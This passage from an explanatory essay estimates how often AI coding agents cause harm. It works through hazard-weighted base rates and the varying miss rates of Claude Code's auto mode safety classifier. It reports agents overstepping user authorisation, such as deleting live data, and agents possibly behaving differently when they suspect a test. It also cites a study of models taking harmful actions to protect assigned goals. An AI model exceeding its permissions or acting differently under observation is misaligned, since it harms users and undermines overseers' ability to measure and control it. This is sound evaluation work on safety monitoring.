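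Both factors are uncertain. Suppose the company checked 5,000 sessions at random and found the hazard in 10, and the sandbox produced 15 harms in 60 runs, each from its own starting state. For $n$ hazards found and $m$ harms observed in a share $q$ of the runs, a rough 95% interval for the product goes up and down by a factor of

$$\exp\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1-q}{m}}\right) = \exp\left(1.96\sqrt{0.10 + 0.05}\right) \approx 2.1$$

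So the rate is probably between one in 4,300 and one in 940. The hazard count contributes 0.10 to the sum under the root and the sandbox runs contribute 0.05, so the company would narrow this range more by checking more sessions than by running more tests.

This interval accounts only for random variation. If backups, a watchful user or the agent's suspicion that it is being tested could make the true value of the 25% figure twice as high or half as high, the range widens to between one in 8,500 and one in 470.

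A real list would have more than one entry. With more invented numbers, a million sessions might look like this:

| Hazard | Sessions | Harm when present | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests point at the live database | 2,000 | 25% | 500 |
| Agent holds a password that allows deletion | 20,000 | 1% | 200 |
| Files are placeholders for documents stored online | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| None of these | 977,900 | 0.002% | 20 |
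| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.078% | 780 |

Each session appears in only one row, so a session with two hazards would need a row of its own. Any average of the percentages must be weighted by the number of sessions in each row. The unweighted average of the first three is 29%, which doesn't describe anything that happens at the company.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) uses the same calculation in its test environments, weighting each situation by its share of the runs that reached a resolution. In one environment, 76.8% of runs reached a resolution and 59.0% of those were harmful, so 45.3% of all runs were both resolved and harmful. In another, 25 of the 94 situations had no resolved runs and were left out of the calculation. A company's estimates can omit a hazard in the same way if none of its sandbox runs gets far enough to encounter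 it.

The row for sessions without a known hazard is the hardest to fill in, because nobody can plant a hazard they haven't thought of. Even 30,000 sandbox runs without harm would be consistent with a harm rate of up to 0.01%, which would mean 98 harms instead of 20.

Incident reports provide a rough check on the total. If one session in 2,000 caused harm, the company with 12 reports of deleted data from 10 million sessions would have had 5,000 such harms, and its users would have reported only about one in 400. People notice when their customer table is gone, so a more likely explanation is that the hazard is rarer than the company thinks, or that the sandbox figure of 25% is too high for its projects.

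The sum assumes that, when the hazard is present, harm is as likely in the sandbox as in deployment. This assumption is easier to examine than label shift because a researcher can add backups or change the permissions and rerun the test.

### One classifier, several miss rates

The classifier behind Claude Code's automatic filter provides some evidence on whether dangerous actions look alike in different collections. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. If dangerous actions looked the same in every collection, the miss rate would also be the same, however rare dangerous actions were in each.

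The miss rate of Claude Code's auto mode classifier varied widely between tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives March 2026 figures of 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out of a system and 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate of 81%. They attribute the difference to the workload and say their result does not contradict Anthropic's figures.

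The 17% is nine misses out of only 52 cases, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic cases is about 4% to 7%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The cases were collected in very different ways. The synthetic ones all concern one kind of harm, and their creators decided what an attempt looks like. The 52 real ones come from sessions in which an Anthropic employee rejected the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions that people overlook, its miss rate on all real dangerous actions is higher than 17%, and if it is good at catching them, the rate is lower. The ambiguous tasks are deliberately hard, so their miss rate isn't meant to describe ordinary use.

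The labels also differ. A synthetic attempt to leak data is dangerous by construction, so its label is rarely in dispute. For most other actions, the label depends on what the user has permitted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) points out that everyday operations, such as pushing code to a shared repository or issuing a refund, can be fine for one user and forbidden for another.

People often disagree about what a user has permitted. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether 106 proposed changes in office tasks were authorised. They reached a clear majority on only 78, and 72 of those matched the benchmark's own label. For the other 28, about a quarter, the benchmark's label alone determines which answer counts as correct. Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 actions labelled dangerous, and people would be split on 26 of them. If it stops the other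 74 and allows those 26, its miss rate is 26%, even though people don't agree that it missed anything.

The August 2026 version missed 11% of the dangerous commands shown to paid testers and 7% of a set of synthetic attacks. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

The same announcement contains a comparison that is closer to outcomes. A model graded real sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they can't serve as base rates, and even the comparison depends on what share of each kind of session the system flags. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of classifier sessions (invented figures), serious harm would occur in 0.063%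 of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all classifier sessions, so the classifier sessions would have the higher rate.

The choice of collection greatly changes a company's forecast of how many dangerous actions will get through. If 1,000 of a million actions are dangerous, a miss rate of 5.7% lets 57 of them run, and 17% lets about 170 run. If the main worry is an agent that oversteps while trying to help, the 52 real cases are probably the better guide despite their small number, and a reasonable forecast is that between 90 and 300 dangerous actions will run.
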